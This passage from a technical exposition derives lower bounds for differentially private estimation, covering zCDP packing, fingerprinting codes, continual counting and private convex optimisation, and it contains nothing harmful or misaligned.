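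Bun and Steinke also cover the cases in between. If the dataset consists of independent blocks, each with ℓ records that may depend on one another in any way, the limit is ρnℓ.

Suppose each person holds one random bit and the mechanism must publish a guess for every person's bit. If the guesses are right with probability (1 + c)/2 on average, they carry at least nc²/2 nats of information about the bits. The bound for independent records allows at most ρn nats, so c can be at most √(2ρ). Randomised response with a small ε has c ≈ ε/2 and ρ ≈ ε²/2, so its c is about half the limit. With ε = 0.1 it is right 52.5 per cent of the time, and no mechanism with the same ρ can exceed 55 per cent, even one run by a trusted curator who sees all the bits. The curator's advantage was much larger for estimating the share of yeses.

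### The packing lemma

The limit on information becomes a limit on accuracy once accuracy forces the output to reveal a lot. Choose a set T of possible answers, any two of them more than a distance r apart, such that each is the exact answer for some dataset of n records. Theorists call such a set a packing. Suppose a ρ-zCDP mechanism comes within r/2 of the exact answer with probability at least 1 − β on every dataset. Then, as Bun and Steinke proved,

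(1 − β) log|T| − log 2 ≤ ρn²,

and so n has to be at least of order √(log|T|/ρ).

To see why, pick an answer Y from T uniformly at random, run the mechanism on a dataset whose exact answer is Y, and round the output to the nearest member Z of T. Whenever the output is within r/2 of Y, no other member of T is as close, so Z equals Y with probability at least 1 − β. Rounding cannot add information, so Z carries at most ρn² nats about Y. On the other side, Y has log|T| nats to begin with. Someone who knows Z can complete the description of Y by stating whether Z is right, which takes at most log 2 nats, and by naming Y in the cases where it is wrong, which takes at most β log|T| nats on average. The information Z carries is therefore at least (1 − β) log|T| − log 2. (This accounting step is Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory.)

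The same packing gives a larger lower bound under ε-DP, where changing all n records shifts the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^(εn). On any one dataset, the output must then fall within r/2 of each member of T with probability at least (1 − β)e^(−εn). These |T| events are disjoint, so their probabilities add up to at most 1, and n is at least about log|T|/ε. With ρ = ε²/2, the zCDP bound is about √(2 log|T|)/ε, smaller by a factor of √(log|T|/2). The two bounds are close when T has few members, but the factor is of order √d when |T| is exponential in the number of parameters d.

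### Averages of yes-or-no attributes

The problem of estimating d averages shows that the square root is correct. Each record is a list of d answers, coded 0 for no and 1 for yes. Bun and Steinke draw a hidden record uniformly from the 2^d possibilities and fill the dataset with n copies of it, so the exact averages are the answers in that record.

Suppose the mechanism's average absolute error across the attributes is at most 0.1 on every dataset. Round each of its d outputs to 0 or 1. Rounding goes wrong only where the error is at least 0.5, which on average happens for at most one attribute in five. Guesses that get four out of five fair coin flips right carry at least 0.19 nats per flip, so the output reveals at least 0.19d nats. The limit is ρn², and therefore

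n ≥ 0.44 · √(d/ρ).

Higher accuracy requires more records. For a target error η below 0.1, the dataset contains 10ηn copies of the hidden record, and the rest of its records are zeros. The exact averages are 10η times the hidden record, so an error of η still leaves at most one attribute in five wrong after rounding. Because only 10ηn records depend on the hidden one, group privacy limits the information to ρ(10ηn)². This gives n ≥ 0.044·√(d/ρ)/η.

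Gaussian noise matches the lower bound up to a constant factor of about 13 for every d, ρ and η. With the variance that ρ-zCDP requires, d/(2ρn²) on each average, its average absolute error is √(d/(πρ))/n, which reaches η at n ≈ 0.56·√(d/ρ)/η. For d = 10,000, η = 0.01 and the matched ρ of 0.0132, every mechanism needs at least about 3,800 records, and Gaussian noise needs about 49,000.

Approximate DP has a lower bound of nearly the same size for this problem, but it needs a different proof, because changing all the copies at once makes the group far larger than the size at which the (ε, δ) guarantee becomes vacuous. For histograms, where the packing lemma also applies, the two definitions give very different lower bounds.

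### From chosen datasets to random samples

Learning theorists judge a mechanism on random samples from a population, and the dataset of copies and zeros is not a typical sample from any population. Kamath, Liu and Zhang (2022), in *Improved Rates for Differentially Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Heavy-Tailed Data*, adapted the argument to samples. Their inequality uses the total variation distance between two populations, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If this distance is a, there is a joint draw, called a coupling, that takes one record from each population so that the two records differ with probability a.

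Take N populations, any two at total variation distance at most a. Pick one of them at random, draw n records from it, run a ρ-zCDP mechanism, and guess the population from the output. The guess is wrong with probability at least

1 − (ρ(n²a² + na(1−a)) + log 2)/log N.

The expression in a comes from counting records. Couple a sample from one population with a sample from another, record by record. The number K of places where the samples differ is binomial, with mean na and variance na(1−a), so the average of K² is n²a² + na(1−a). Turning one sample into the other takes about na changed records, and group privacy charges ρ times the square of that number. By convexity, the KL divergence between the output distributions for the two populations is at most the average of ρK². The rest of the proof repeats the packing lemma, with the identity of the population in place of Y. (The proof that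 Kamath and colleagues print bounds the information about the whole sample and averages over independent samples before coupling them. That order of steps does not give the stated bound, but coupling each pair first does.)

For the d averages, start from a list of N ≥ e^(d/32) records, any two of which differ in at least a quarter of the attributes. A standard result on error-correcting codes, the Varshamov–Gilbert theorem, guarantees that such a list exists. In population i, a person has record i from the list with probability a and an all-zero record otherwise. Any two of these populations are at distance a, and their true averages differ by at least a/2 in root mean square across the attributes. The inequality keeps the guess unreliable as long as ρn²a² is below a small multiple of d. Setting ρn²a² ≈ d gives a ≈ √d/(n√ρ), so the error of every ρ-zCDP mechanism is at least of order

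√d/(n√ρ),

which is the privacy term for d averages, now proved for random samples.

When n = d = 10,000, a = 0.01 and ρ has the matched value of 0.0132, the sample contains about 100 non-zero records, all identical. Without privacy, one of these records would be enough to identify the population. Under any mechanism that satisfies zCDP at this ρ, identifying the population from the output gives the wrong answer more than half the time.

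Because one record is enough to identify the population, these populations give no lower bound for learners without privacy. Deriving the statistical term requires a different set of populations, such as normal distributions with nearby means. Kamath and colleagues take the larger of the private bound and the classical one in their full inequality. They also use scaled-up versions of the mostly-zero populations to study heavy-tailed data.

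### Couplings as a general method

Fano's inequality gives nothing when there are only two populations, because log 2 cancels the whole of log N. Lalanne and colleagues fill the gap with a zCDP version of Le Cam's method, the standard statistical argument from two hypotheses. If two datasets differ in K records, the KL divergence between the outputs is at most ρK². Pinsker's inequality, which bounds total variation distance by √(KL/2), then puts the two output distributions within K√(ρ/2) of each other. Averaging over a coupling replaces K by na, so on at least one of the two populations the guess is wrong with probability at least

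½ · (1 − na√(ρ/2)).

For the yes-or-no survey, this argument uses two populations whose yes rates differ by 1/(2n√ρ) and gives a worst-case squared error of at least 1/(64ρn²) whenever n√ρ ≥ 2. The variance of Gaussian noise, 1/(2ρn²), is 32 times as large but depends on ρ and n in the same way. With sampling error included, the optimal squared error is of order max{1/n, 1/(ρn²)}, so privacy adds more error than sampling once ρ falls below about 1/n.

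Both bounds follow the same two-step scheme. The first step fixes one dataset for each of the N populations and bounds the average error of any private test from below, using only the number of records in which the datasets differ. The second step averages this bound over a coupling of all N samples. Every coupling gives a valid lower bound, and the best one makes the samples as alike as possible, so finding it is an optimal transport problem. The scheme also handles dependent records, such as the successive states of a Markov chain, because one can couple two chains a step at a time.

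A coupling of more than two populations cannot always minimize every pair's probability of disagreement at once. Take three variables, uniform on {−1, 0}, {0, 1} and {1, −1}. Each pair is at total variation distance 1/2, so if every pair reached its minimum, there would be 1.5 disagreements on average. But no value belongs to all three sets, so at least two pairs disagree in every draw. Lalanne and colleagues use a construction by Angel and Spinka that keeps every pair's probability of disagreement within twice its minimum.

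In return, their inequality depends on the average distance between populations, while Kamath and colleagues' depends on the largest. Suppose 999 populations lie close together and one lies far from all of them. The largest distance is then near 1, and the bound based on it is nearly useless. Only about 0.2 per cent of pairs include the outlier, so it has little effect on the average. For zCDP, this improvement does not strictly require the joint coupling, because the proof that couples each pair separately also allows each pair its own distance, without the factor of 2.

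Such direct proofs can give much stronger bounds than those borrowed from approximate DP. For example, when ρ = 0.0001 and two datasets differ in 70 records, the direct argument, which involves no δ, shows that any test is wrong with an average probability of at least 0.25. The sharpest two-dataset inequality that Lalanne and colleagues prove for approximate DP, combined with the standard conversion, gives a lower bound of less than 0.06 for every δ. A large δ weakens this bound because its contribution grows with each changed record, while a small δ weakens it by raising ε through the factor √log(1/δ).

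A direct packing proof can give a lower bound that is too weak. For the mean of d-dimensional normal data with variance s² in each coordinate, Lalanne and colleagues prove that the privacy requirement forces a squared error of at least order s²d/(n²ρ). The natural mechanism, which clips each record to a distance of about s√d from a rough centre and adds Gaussian noise, has squared error of order s²d²/(n²ρ), which is d times larger. The mechanism is close to optimal, and the lower bound is loose because two normal populations at total variation distance a have means only about a·s apart, whereas the mostly-zero populations at the same distance have means about a√d apart. Fingerprinting arguments, which test whether a given person's record was in the data, raise the lower bound by a factor of d, up to logarithms.

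### Recovering communities in a network

Group privacy can give a strong bound even when k is tiny, if the mechanism has to succeed almost always. In *Near-optimal node-private community estimation in polynomial-time*, Marchis, Klopp and colleagues (2026) study how to recover hidden communities exactly in a network of n nodes. The communities have equal size, and links are more likely inside a community than between two. Each node counts as one person, so neighbouring networks may differ in all the links of a single node. Marchis and colleagues show that under ρ-zCDP, any method whose failure probability shrinks like a power of 1/n needs ρ of order log n or more, so relaxing ε-DP to zCDP does not remove the need for a privacy parameter that grows with the network. Their algorithm satisfies ε-DP with ε of order log n.

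A bound of this size can be derived by changing only two records. Suppose we swap two nodes that belong to different communities. We can couple the random networks before and after the swap so that they differ only in the links of those two nodes, and group privacy with k = 2 then limits the KL divergence between the outputs to 4ρ. If the method fails with probability at most 1/n, it returns the original division with probability at least 1 − 1/n before the swap and at most 1/n after it. The KL divergence between the outputs must therefore be at least about log n, so ρ must be at least about (log n)/4. For a million nodes, this lower bound is about 3.5, which the standard conversion turns into ε ≈ 19 at δ = 10⁻⁸.

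## Fingerprinting under approximate privacy

Strong lower bounds for approximate DP need a different argument than lower bounds for zCDP do, because the (ε, δ) guarantee often becomes vacuous for groups of more than a few dozen records.

### Where group privacy runs out

Suppose D and D′ differ in k records, and change those records one at a time. The first change gives

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] + δ,

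where D₁ is the dataset after one change. Applying the definition to D₁ and the next dataset multiplies the probability by another e^ε and adds e^ε·δ. After k changes,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

The last term grows exponentially in k. Once it reaches 1, at about k = log(1/δ)/ε, every mechanism satisfies the inequality, private or not. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁸, the term is 0.38 for 18 records and 1.04 for 19, so the inequality guarantees nothing beyond 18 records. With ε = 0.1, the limit is 161 records.

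No better proof could extend the guarantee much further. Suppose we add Laplace noise of scale 1 to a count, redrawing until the noise falls within 18.3 of zero. This satisfies (1, 10⁻⁸)-DP, because changing one record shifts the range of possible outputs by at most 1, and the outputs that only one dataset can produce have total probability just under 10⁻⁸. But if 37 people change their answers, the count can move by 37. The two ranges then don't overlap, so the output reveals which dataset produced it.

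For the same 37 people, zCDP with the matched ρ of 0.0132 limits the average privacy loss to 37²ρ, or about 18. This is poor protection, but a packing argument can still use the limit.

### Packing with small groups

Packing still works if the datasets in the packing differ in only a few records. Mansouri uses such a packing to extend a bound for finite classes to approximate DP. A learner chooses among M predictors, and predictor j errs on all of M informative records except record j. In population j, a small share p of people hold record j, and everyone else holds the same blank record, on which no predictor errs. The learner has to find predictor j, since any other choice has excess risk p.

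On a dataset of n blank records, the learner picks each predictor with some probability, and these M probabilities average 1/M. A sample from population j contains at most about k = 4np informative records at least three times out of four, so it differs from the blank dataset in k places instead of n. By group privacy, the learner's chance of finding the right predictor, averaged over the populations, is at most

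1/4 + e^(kε)/M + k·e^(kε)·δ.

If p is a small multiple of log M/(εn), then e^(kε) is at most √M, and the second term is small. The third term is small if δ is at most a small constant times 1/(k√M). Under that condition the learner usually fails, and its excess risk is at least of order log M/(εn), as under pure DP.

The lower bound for estimating a single average needs only two populations, and the condition relaxes to δ ≤ c/k, where c is a small constant and k is of order 1/ε or less. For any constant ε, δ = 1/n² meets this condition once n is large. The privacy term 1/(nε) for one average therefore also holds under approximate DP.

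The condition on δ keeps the number of populations, M, below about 1/δ², which is much more restrictive when there are many averages. At a fixed error, packing therefore cannot show that a learner needs more than order log(1/δ)/ε records. The packing for d averages under zCDP used e^(d/32) populations, so with d = 10,000 the condition would require δ to be below about 10⁻⁶⁸.

### Tracing people through accurate answers

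Before 2013, the best lower bound on the number of records needed to estimate d averages under approximate DP was of order log d, while the best algorithms needed about √d. *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy*, by Mark Bun, Jonathan Ullman and Salil Vadhan, closed most of this gap using fingerprinting codes, which were designed to trace pirated copies of digital content.

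A fingerprinting code, which Dan Boneh and James Shaw introduced in the 1990s, gives every buyer of a film a copy with a different hidden string of d bits. Several buyers may combine their copies into a pirate copy, but wherever all their strings agree, the pirate copy must contain the shared bit. A tracing algorithm identifies at least one of those buyers from the bits of the pirate copy. Gábor Tardos constructed codes that do this for n buyers with d of order n², up to logarithmic factors.

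Bun, Ullman and Vadhan use the hidden strings as records in a dataset. If all n people have a 1 in position j, the exact average there is 1, and any answer within 1/3 of it rounds to 1. The rounded answers therefore obey the rule for pirate copies, so the tracing algorithm can name someone in the dataset. A private mechanism can't allow this, because it would have to give nearly the same answers if that person's record were replaced, and the tracing algorithm would then accuse someone who was not in the data. So no private mechanism can answer d ≈ n² such questions from n records, which means n must be at least of order √d, up to logarithms. The three also proved a partial converse, that any lower bound of this sort for counting questions yields an object much like a fingerprinting code.

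Later proofs dropped the codes and kept the test for membership. Kamath, Mouzakis and Singhal (2023), in *New Lower Bounds for Private Estimation and a Generalized Fingerprinting Lemma*, set out the common pattern. Code each yes as 1 and each no as −1. For each attribute j, draw a bias p_j uniformly from the interval between −1 and 1, and then draw n people whose attribute j has mean p_j, independently across people and attributes. The mechanism sees these records and releases an estimate M_j of each bias, also between −1 and 1. The score of person i is

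Z_i = Σ_j (M_j − p_j)(X_ij − p_j),

where X_ij is that person's value for attribute j. The score is large if the released answers miss the true biases in the same direction as the person's own record.

With exact averages, n = 100 people and d = 10,000 attributes, a person in the sample has an average score of about 67. Someone from the same population who was not in the sample has an average score of 0, with a standard deviation of about 7. Anyone who knows the biases can therefore almost always tell whether a person was in the sample.

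**Accuracy forces a large total score.** Consider one attribute, and let g(p) be the expected released answer when the bias is p. Differentiating the probability of the sample with respect to p gives

(1 − p²) · g′(p) = E[M · Σ_i (X_i − p)].

The right side is the expected total score for this attribute, because X_i − p has mean zero and replacing M by M − p changes nothing. Now average over p. The factor 1 − p² is zero at both ends of the interval, so integration by parts leaves

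E[Σ_i (M − p)(X_i − p)] = 2·E[pM].

Since (M − p)² = M² − 2pM + p² and p² averages 1/3, the total score is at least 1/3 minus the mean squared error. This inequality can't be improved, because a mechanism that always answers 0 has a score of zero and a mean squared error of 1/3. For d attributes with a mean squared error of at most 1/6 each, the n scores add up to at least d/6.

**Privacy keeps each score small.** Replace person i's record with a fresh draw from the population and run the mechanism again, but compute the score with the old record. The new answers don't depend on the old record, so this score has mean zero. Its variance is at most the total squared error, d/6, so its typical size is at most √(d/6). The real dataset and the altered one are neighbours, and (ε, δ)-DP limits how much the average score can differ between them. No score can exceed 4d in size, and working through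 the definition gives

E[Z_i] ≤ (e^ε − 1)·√(d/6) + 8δd.

Putting the two sides together, d/6 ≤ n·((e^ε − 1)·√(d/6) + 8δd). If δ is at most 1/(96n), the δ term accounts for at most half of the left side, and the rest gives

n ≥ 0.2·√d/(e^ε − 1),

which is of order √d/ε for ε up to 1. No group of records appears anywhere in the argument. It changes one person at a time and adds up n small effects.

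The same two steps work for smaller errors if we draw the biases from a short interval around zero and weight each attribute's part of the score by a factor that vanishes at the interval's ends. They show that a root-mean-square error of α, for α up to 0.4, requires n ≥ √d/(12(e^ε − 1)α). With a million attributes, α = 0.1 and ε = 1, the bound is 485 records. Without privacy, 100 records are enough, and adding Gaussian noise at δ = 10⁻⁸ takes about 102,000. Much of the gap between 485 and 102,000 comes from crude constants. Part of it is a factor of √log(1/δ), about 4.3 here, which is absent from the bound because the proof uses δ only in the condition δ ≤ 1/(96n).

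For richer sets of questions, privacy can increase the number of records needed at every level of accuracy. Bun, Ullman and Vadhan considered questions about combinations of ℓ attributes, such as the share of people who smoke, exercise and own a car. Accurate answers to these questions on n records also give answers to most one-attribute questions on a smaller dataset of about n/ℓ records. The √d bound applies to that smaller dataset, so n must be at least of order ℓ√d, up to logarithms. A further step that accounts for the error α raises the bound to ℓ√d/α², provided that α is not too small compared with d. Sampling alone requires order ℓ·log d/α² records, so in that range privacy multiplies the number needed by about √d.

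### Copying records to recover the factor √log(1/δ)

Releasing d averages with Gaussian noise requires a sample size of order √(d·log(1/δ))/(αε), where α is the average error per attribute. Steinke and Ullman (2015), in *Between Pure and Approximate Differential Privacy*, proved that every (ε, δ)-DP mechanism requires a sample of at least this order. Their proof uses group privacy, but only for groups small enough that the guarantee remains nontrivial.

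Suppose M is a (1, δ)-differentially private mechanism that answers d averages on n records with an average error of 1/10. We can use M to build a mechanism for n/k people by copying each person's record k times, filling any leftover places with a fixed record, and running M on the result. The averages stay almost the same, so the new mechanism is about as accurate as M. Each person now occupies k records, so the privacy parameters become k and δ(e^k − 1)/(e − 1).

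Now let the n/k records be the strings of a fingerprinting code whose tracing algorithm accuses any given innocent person with probability at most δ. M is accurate in at least one run in ten, and the tracing algorithm almost always names someone when it is, so it names someone in at least 9 per cent of runs. Some person therefore has a probability of at least k/(12n) of being the one it names. After a fixed record takes that person's place, this probability is at most δ. Group privacy links the two cases:

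k/(12n) ≤ e^k·δ + δ(e^k − 1)/(e − 1) < e^(k+1)·δ.

This is false if k is at most log(1/(12nδ)) − 1. For such k, the accurate private mechanism can't exist unless d is too small for the code.

The code for n/k people needs a length of order (n/k)²·log(1/δ). Copying divides the required length by k², while keeping false accusations very rare multiplies it by log(1/δ). With k proportional to log(1/δ), the two changes together divide the length by log(1/δ). So d can be at most of order n²/log(1/δ), which gives n ≥ Ω(√(d·log(1/δ))).

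The other two parameters come from a similar construction. Copying each record another 1/ε times turns a mechanism with a small ε into one with ε = 1. Padding the dataset with records whose answers cancel out shrinks the averages, so an error of α in the padded dataset corresponds to an error of 1/10 in the original one. An (ε, δ)-DP mechanism with error α on n records therefore yields a mechanism with ε = 1 and error 1/10 on about αεn records, and

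n ≥ Ω(√(d·log(1/δ))/(αε)).

In total, each original record appears about log(1/δ)/ε times among the hard data, which is as many copies as group privacy allows.

The theorem covers every δ between 2^(−Ω(n)) and 1/n^(1+Ω(1)). The upper limit arises because the proof has to single out one person among many. With n = 10,000 and δ = 10⁻¹², the largest usable number of copies k is 14, about half of log(1/δ). With δ = 10⁻⁶ it is 1, so copying doesn't strengthen the bound. A lower limit is needed because Laplace noise achieves the same accuracy under pure DP with order d/(αε) records. Once log(1/δ) is as large as d, the theorem's bound matches this number, and a smaller δ doesn't require more records.

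At the matched ρ, the direct zCDP bound for d averages agrees with Steinke and Ullman's bound up to a constant. For this problem, zCDP and (ε, δ)-DP therefore require the same number of records up to a constant, and the logarithm reflects a real increase in the records needed as δ shrinks.

The lower bound is on the average error over attributes, so it also holds for the error on the worst attribute. Independent noise is not the best method for the worst attribute, because a few of the d draws are usually large. Under pure DP, Laplace noise needs an extra factor of log d in the number of records. Steinke and Ullman remove this factor by drawing the errors together, from a distribution whose density depends only on the largest absolute error. For approximate DP, they add Gaussian noise and then run a second private algorithm that finds and corrects the few attributes with large errors. This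 takes order √(d·log(1/δ)·log log d)/(αε) records, which is within a factor of √(log log d) of the lower bound.

### Correlated attributes and other models

The privacy step above relied on the attributes being independent, since otherwise the variance of a score could be much larger. Fingerprinting therefore could not be applied to problems such as estimating a covariance matrix, where the quantities to estimate are averages of products of two attributes, and products that share an attribute depend on each other.

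Kamath and colleagues extended the method to exponential families, which include the normal, Bernoulli and Poisson distributions. These distributions have densities of the form h(x)·exp(η·T(x) − Z(η)), where η is a list of unknown parameters and T(x) is a list of statistics of one record. For normal data with mean zero, T(x) consists of products of pairs of attributes. The score correlates the error in the estimate of η with T(x) minus its mean, instead of with the record itself. Kamath and colleagues show that if η_j is uniform on an interval of length R, the total score plus the squared error is at least R²/12. For biases between −1 and 1, this bound is the 1/3 from the earlier calculation. In the bound that privacy places on the score, the covariance matrix of T(x) replaces the sum of separate variances, so the attributes need not be independent.

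For normal data in d dimensions, the lemma shows that estimating the covariance matrix to a total error of α (the square root of the sum of squared errors over all entries) requires order d²/(αε) records. Earlier proofs of a d² bound covered only pure DP. The paper also gives a bound for the spectral error (the largest error in the variance along any one direction). An estimate with spectral error α has total error at most α√d, so the first bound implies that order d^1.5/(αε) records are needed, for α up to order 1/√d. Without privacy, order d records are enough at constant error, so the number of extra records needed for privacy grows with the dimension.

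Cai, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Score Attack*, generalised the method in another direction. Statisticians use the word "score" for the gradient of the log-likelihood, which describes how a small change in each parameter would alter the probability of a record. For a yes-or-no attribute with bias p, it equals (x − p)/(1 − p²), so the earlier test was already using it, up to a factor. The score attack takes any model with a smooth likelihood and tests whether a record z was in the data by computing the inner product of the estimation error with the score of z:

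A(z) = ⟨M(X) − θ, S_θ(z)⟩,

where θ is the true parameter and S_θ(z) the score. A lower bound follows if A(z) is small on average for outsiders and large on average for participants whenever M is accurate. For exponential families, the score is exactly T(x) minus its mean, and the two papers' main lemmas are essentially the same.

Cai and colleagues apply the attack to generalised linear models such as logistic regression, to rankings based on pairwise comparisons, and to estimating a smooth curve. One application needs a modified attack. In a sparse model only s of the d coefficients are non-zero, and a large part of the difficulty is to find which ones. This is a discrete choice, with no gradient to take. They replace the gradient with the exact change in likelihood when one non-zero coefficient moves to another position, and add up these changes along a path of such swaps. With H = s·log(ed/s),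 the squared error is at least of order

H/n + H²/(n²ε²·log(en)).

The statistical term is proportional to H and the privacy term to H², apart from the logarithm. With a million coefficients, ten of them non-zero, H is about 125.

### Running counts

Fingerprinting and limited group privacy arguments both depend on whether someone can detect a change from accurate answers. A 2026 lower bound for continual counting combines this idea with a hidden location. In continual counting, n bits arrive one at a time, each about one person, and the mechanism must publish the running total after every bit. A hospital that reports the number of infections to date each morning has this problem, as do some methods for training models, which need running sums of gradients.

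The standard solution since 2010 has been the binary tree mechanism. For a stream of eight days, it computes noisy totals for each day, each block of two days, each block of four days and the whole period. The count through day 7 is the total for days 1–4, plus the total for days 5–6, plus the total for day 7. In a stream of n days, each person affects only about log n totals, and each running count adds up at most about log n of them. The expected error of the worst running count is of order log²n/ε with Laplace noise and log^(3/2)n·√log(1/δ)/ε with Gaussian noise.

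For years the best general lower bound for continual counting was of order log n/ε, from a packing argument for pure DP. *The Binary Tree Mechanism is Optimal for Differentially Private Continual Counting* (Bairaktari, Dahl and Larsen, 2026) raised it to log^(3/2)n for fixed ε and a small fixed δ, and to log²n/ε for pure DP. The approximate-DP bound appeared first. ChatGPT 6 Astra, an OpenAI model, then found a proof that also covers the usual, much smaller values of δ. *Tight Lower Bounds for Differentially Private Continual Counting* (Harrison and Leeman, 2026) published this proof in September, and *On GPT Astra's Proof of Lower Bound on Differentially Private Continual Counting* (Upadhyay, 2026) worked out its steps in detail.

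The November version, which Harrison and Leeman developed with Astra and several of Google's Gemini models, has a simpler proof and a stronger result. For ε up to 1 and long enough streams, the worst-count error of every (ε, δ)-DP mechanism is at least of order

- log²(nε)/ε if δ ≤ 1/n;
- log^(3/2)(nε)·√log(ε/δ)/ε if δ lies between 1/n and ε/2.

The tree mechanism matches both rates when its leaves are small blocks of the stream. The lower bounds hold even for a mechanism that receives the whole stream in advance.

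The proof starts from a list of random bits and repeats each bit k times to make a stream. It then makes a second stream by flipping all k copies of the bit at a random position J. An attacker sees the noisy counts for the first stream but knows only the second stream. Subtracting the second stream's true counts and dividing by k leaves the mechanism's error divided by k, plus a step of height 1, up or down, at block J. If the mechanism's error is small compared with k, the attacker can find the step.

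To find the true block J, the attacker divides the stream into quarters, divides each quarter into quarters, and so on. At each level, the attacker compares the average error in different quarters to give each quarter a weight, with the four weights adding up to zero. A block's score is the sum of the weights of the quarters that contain it, one from each level. If the mechanism is accurate, J's score grows by about 1/2 per level. If the noisy counts came from the second stream instead, they would hold no information about J, and its score would be a random walk around zero, very unlikely to get so high. Since the two streams differ in k records, group privacy bounds the probability of so high a score on the first stream by e^(kε) times that small probability, plus δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

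A larger k gives a stronger bound, since a bigger step takes more noise to hide. But the added term has to stay below a constant, 1/4 in the proof, so k can't exceed order log(ε/δ)/ε. Group privacy stops giving a useful guarantee at the same limit. k also can't exceed order log(nε)/ε, because the factor e^(kε) would then outweigh the small probability of the random walk. The error bound is of order log^(3/2)(nε)·√(k/ε), and setting k to the smaller of the two limits gives the two cases above. The September proof used a different score and obtained log(nε)·min{log(nε), log(ε/δ)}/ε, as Upadhyay derives step by step. This bound is equally strong if δ is a power of 1/n or smaller, but it gives only log n for a fixed δ.

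Because of its constants, the November proof as written covers only streams with nε above e^5500. It establishes how the error grows but gives no useful numerical bound for a stream of a million events.

For δ ≤ 1/n, relaxing ε-DP to (ε, δ)-DP improves the error by at most a constant factor. The result for large δ also gives a bound for zCDP. A 0.1-zCDP mechanism satisfies (0.85, 1/4)-DP by the standard conversion, so its error is at least of order log^(3/2)n, which the Gaussian tree achieves. The best error therefore grows like log^(3/2)n at a fixed ρ, but like log²n at a fixed ε with δ = 1/n. The two rates agree once ρ is matched to (ε, δ), because with δ = 1/n the matched ρ shrinks in proportion to 1/log n.

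## The privacy term when gradients are bounded

Estimating d averages is a special case of convex learning, in which the learner picks a list of d parameters w from a convex set to make a convex loss small on new data. Logistic regression, support vector machines and medians all have this form. Exact solutions can reveal records directly. For example, the median of an odd number of incomes is one person's income, and the usual description of a trained support vector machine contains exact data points.

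In the standard setting, the gradient of the loss on any single record has length at most L everywhere in the set, and the set has diameter D. The losses of two parameter lists then differ by at most LD, so no learner's excess risk exceeds LD, and LD is a common factor in all the rates. With constants dropped, the best possible excess risk is:

| Definition | Excess risk |
|---|---|
| (ε, δ)-DP | LD · (1/√n + √(d log(1/δ))/(nε)) |
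| ρ-zCDP | LD · (1/√n + √d/(n√ρ)) |
| ε-DP | LD · (1/√n + d/(nε)) |

Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, found the first and third privacy terms, up to logarithms, for the loss on the sample itself. Their guarantees for new data were weaker. With d = n and a constant ε, their bound on the excess risk under (ε, δ)-DP shrank only like n^(−1/4). In 2019 Bassily and colleagues closed this gap and obtained the first row of the table. The second row comes from *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Feldman, Koren and Talwar, 2020), which uses ρ²/2 for the privacy parameter, so its ρ is √(2ρ) in the notation used here.

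### Noisy gradient descent

Gradient descent repeatedly moves w against the average gradient of the sample, with step size η, and projects the result back into the allowed set. The private version adds Gaussian noise to each average gradient. Replacing one record moves the average gradient by at most 2L/n. For T steps to satisfy ρ-zCDP together, it is enough for each to satisfy (ρ/T)-zCDP, which requires noise with variance σ² = 2L²T/(n²ρ) in every coordinate.

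The standard analysis of gradient descent bounds the excess loss on the sample, for the average of all the iterates, by

D²/(2ηT) + η(L² + dσ²)/2.

With the best choice of η this is at most

LD/√T + LD·√(2d)/(n√ρ).

The privacy term does not depend on the number of steps, T. Doubling T doubles the variance of the noise in each step, but averaging over twice as many steps cancels the increase.

A model that fits the sample well may still do badly on new data. Bassily and colleagues control this with a stability argument. If the loss is smooth enough, a gradient step never pushes two nearby parameter lists further apart, so replacing one record shifts the iterates by at most 2ηL/n per step. The loss of the averaged model on any record then changes by at most about ηL²T/n, and the expected gap between new data and the sample is no larger than that. Too many steps now do harm. Adding the gap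 to the bound above, taking T = n and choosing the best η gives an excess risk of at most

LD · √(3/n + 2d/(n²ρ)),

which contains both terms of the zCDP rate with explicit constants. Running the same algorithm at the matched ρ gives the (ε, δ) rate.

### Pure DP needs a different algorithm

Noisy gradient descent does poorly under ε-DP because each of the T steps can use only ε/T of the privacy budget, which requires noise of length about 2LdT/(nε). Averaging over the steps reduces the noise by only a factor of √T, so the privacy term is about 2LD·d√T/(nε) and grows with the number of steps. Even the best T leaves an error of order LD·√(d/(nε)), whereas LD·d/(nε) is possible. Lowy also attributes the failure of gradient methods here to pure DP lacking the more favorable composition rule of zCDP.

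The exponential mechanism avoids composition by drawing w once. In Bassily and colleagues' version, the probability density of w is proportional to exp(−c·F(w)), where F(w) is the average loss on the sample and c = nε/(2LD). Replacing one record changes n·F by a function whose largest and smallest values differ by at most 2LD, so the privacy loss is at most ε.

The expected excess loss is at most d/c = 2LD·d/(nε), and the proof is short. Let w* be the best parameter list on the sample, and let V(c) be the integral of exp(−c(F(w) − F(w*))) over the allowed set. The expected excess loss is the rate at which log V(c) falls as c grows. Now stretch the set around w* by a factor of c, which multiplies the integral by c^d. As c grows, the stretched set grows too, and convexity of F makes the integrand larger at every stretched point. So c^d·V(c) never falls, which means that log V(c) falls no faster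 than d·log c rises, at a rate of at most d/c. (The 2014 proof reaches the same order by comparing the volumes of successive shells around w*.)

Localisation also gives the optimal rate on new data. Bassily and colleagues used it to shrink the search region for strongly convex losses, and Feldman and colleagues turned it into an optimal algorithm for zCDP. In each phase, the algorithm runs gradient descent over part of the data, using each record once. Replacing a record moves the result by at most 2ηL, so Gaussian noise of length about ηL√(2d/ρ) makes the result private. The noisy result only has to be a good starting point for the next phase, which uses fresh records and smaller steps. Starting a pass at distance R from a good solution adds about R²/(ηn) to the excess loss. If each phase has half the records and a quarter of the step size of the one before, the excess loss from the noise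 halves with each phase and sums to a constant times dηL²/(ρn). With η equal to D/L times the smaller of 1/√n and √(ρ/d), the total excess loss matches the second row of the table.

Under ε-DP, we can replace the Gaussian noise with a d-dimensional version of Laplace noise, whose length is about 2ηLd/ε. The same calculation, with d/ε in place of √(d/ρ), gives the third row. Lowy combines localisation with this kind of noise in an algorithm that also handles unbounded gradients. For bounded gradients, the 2026 result implies that, with probability at least 1 − β, the excess risk is at most the third row with its privacy term multiplied by log(1/β) and its statistical term by √log(1/β).

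### A good learner can estimate averages

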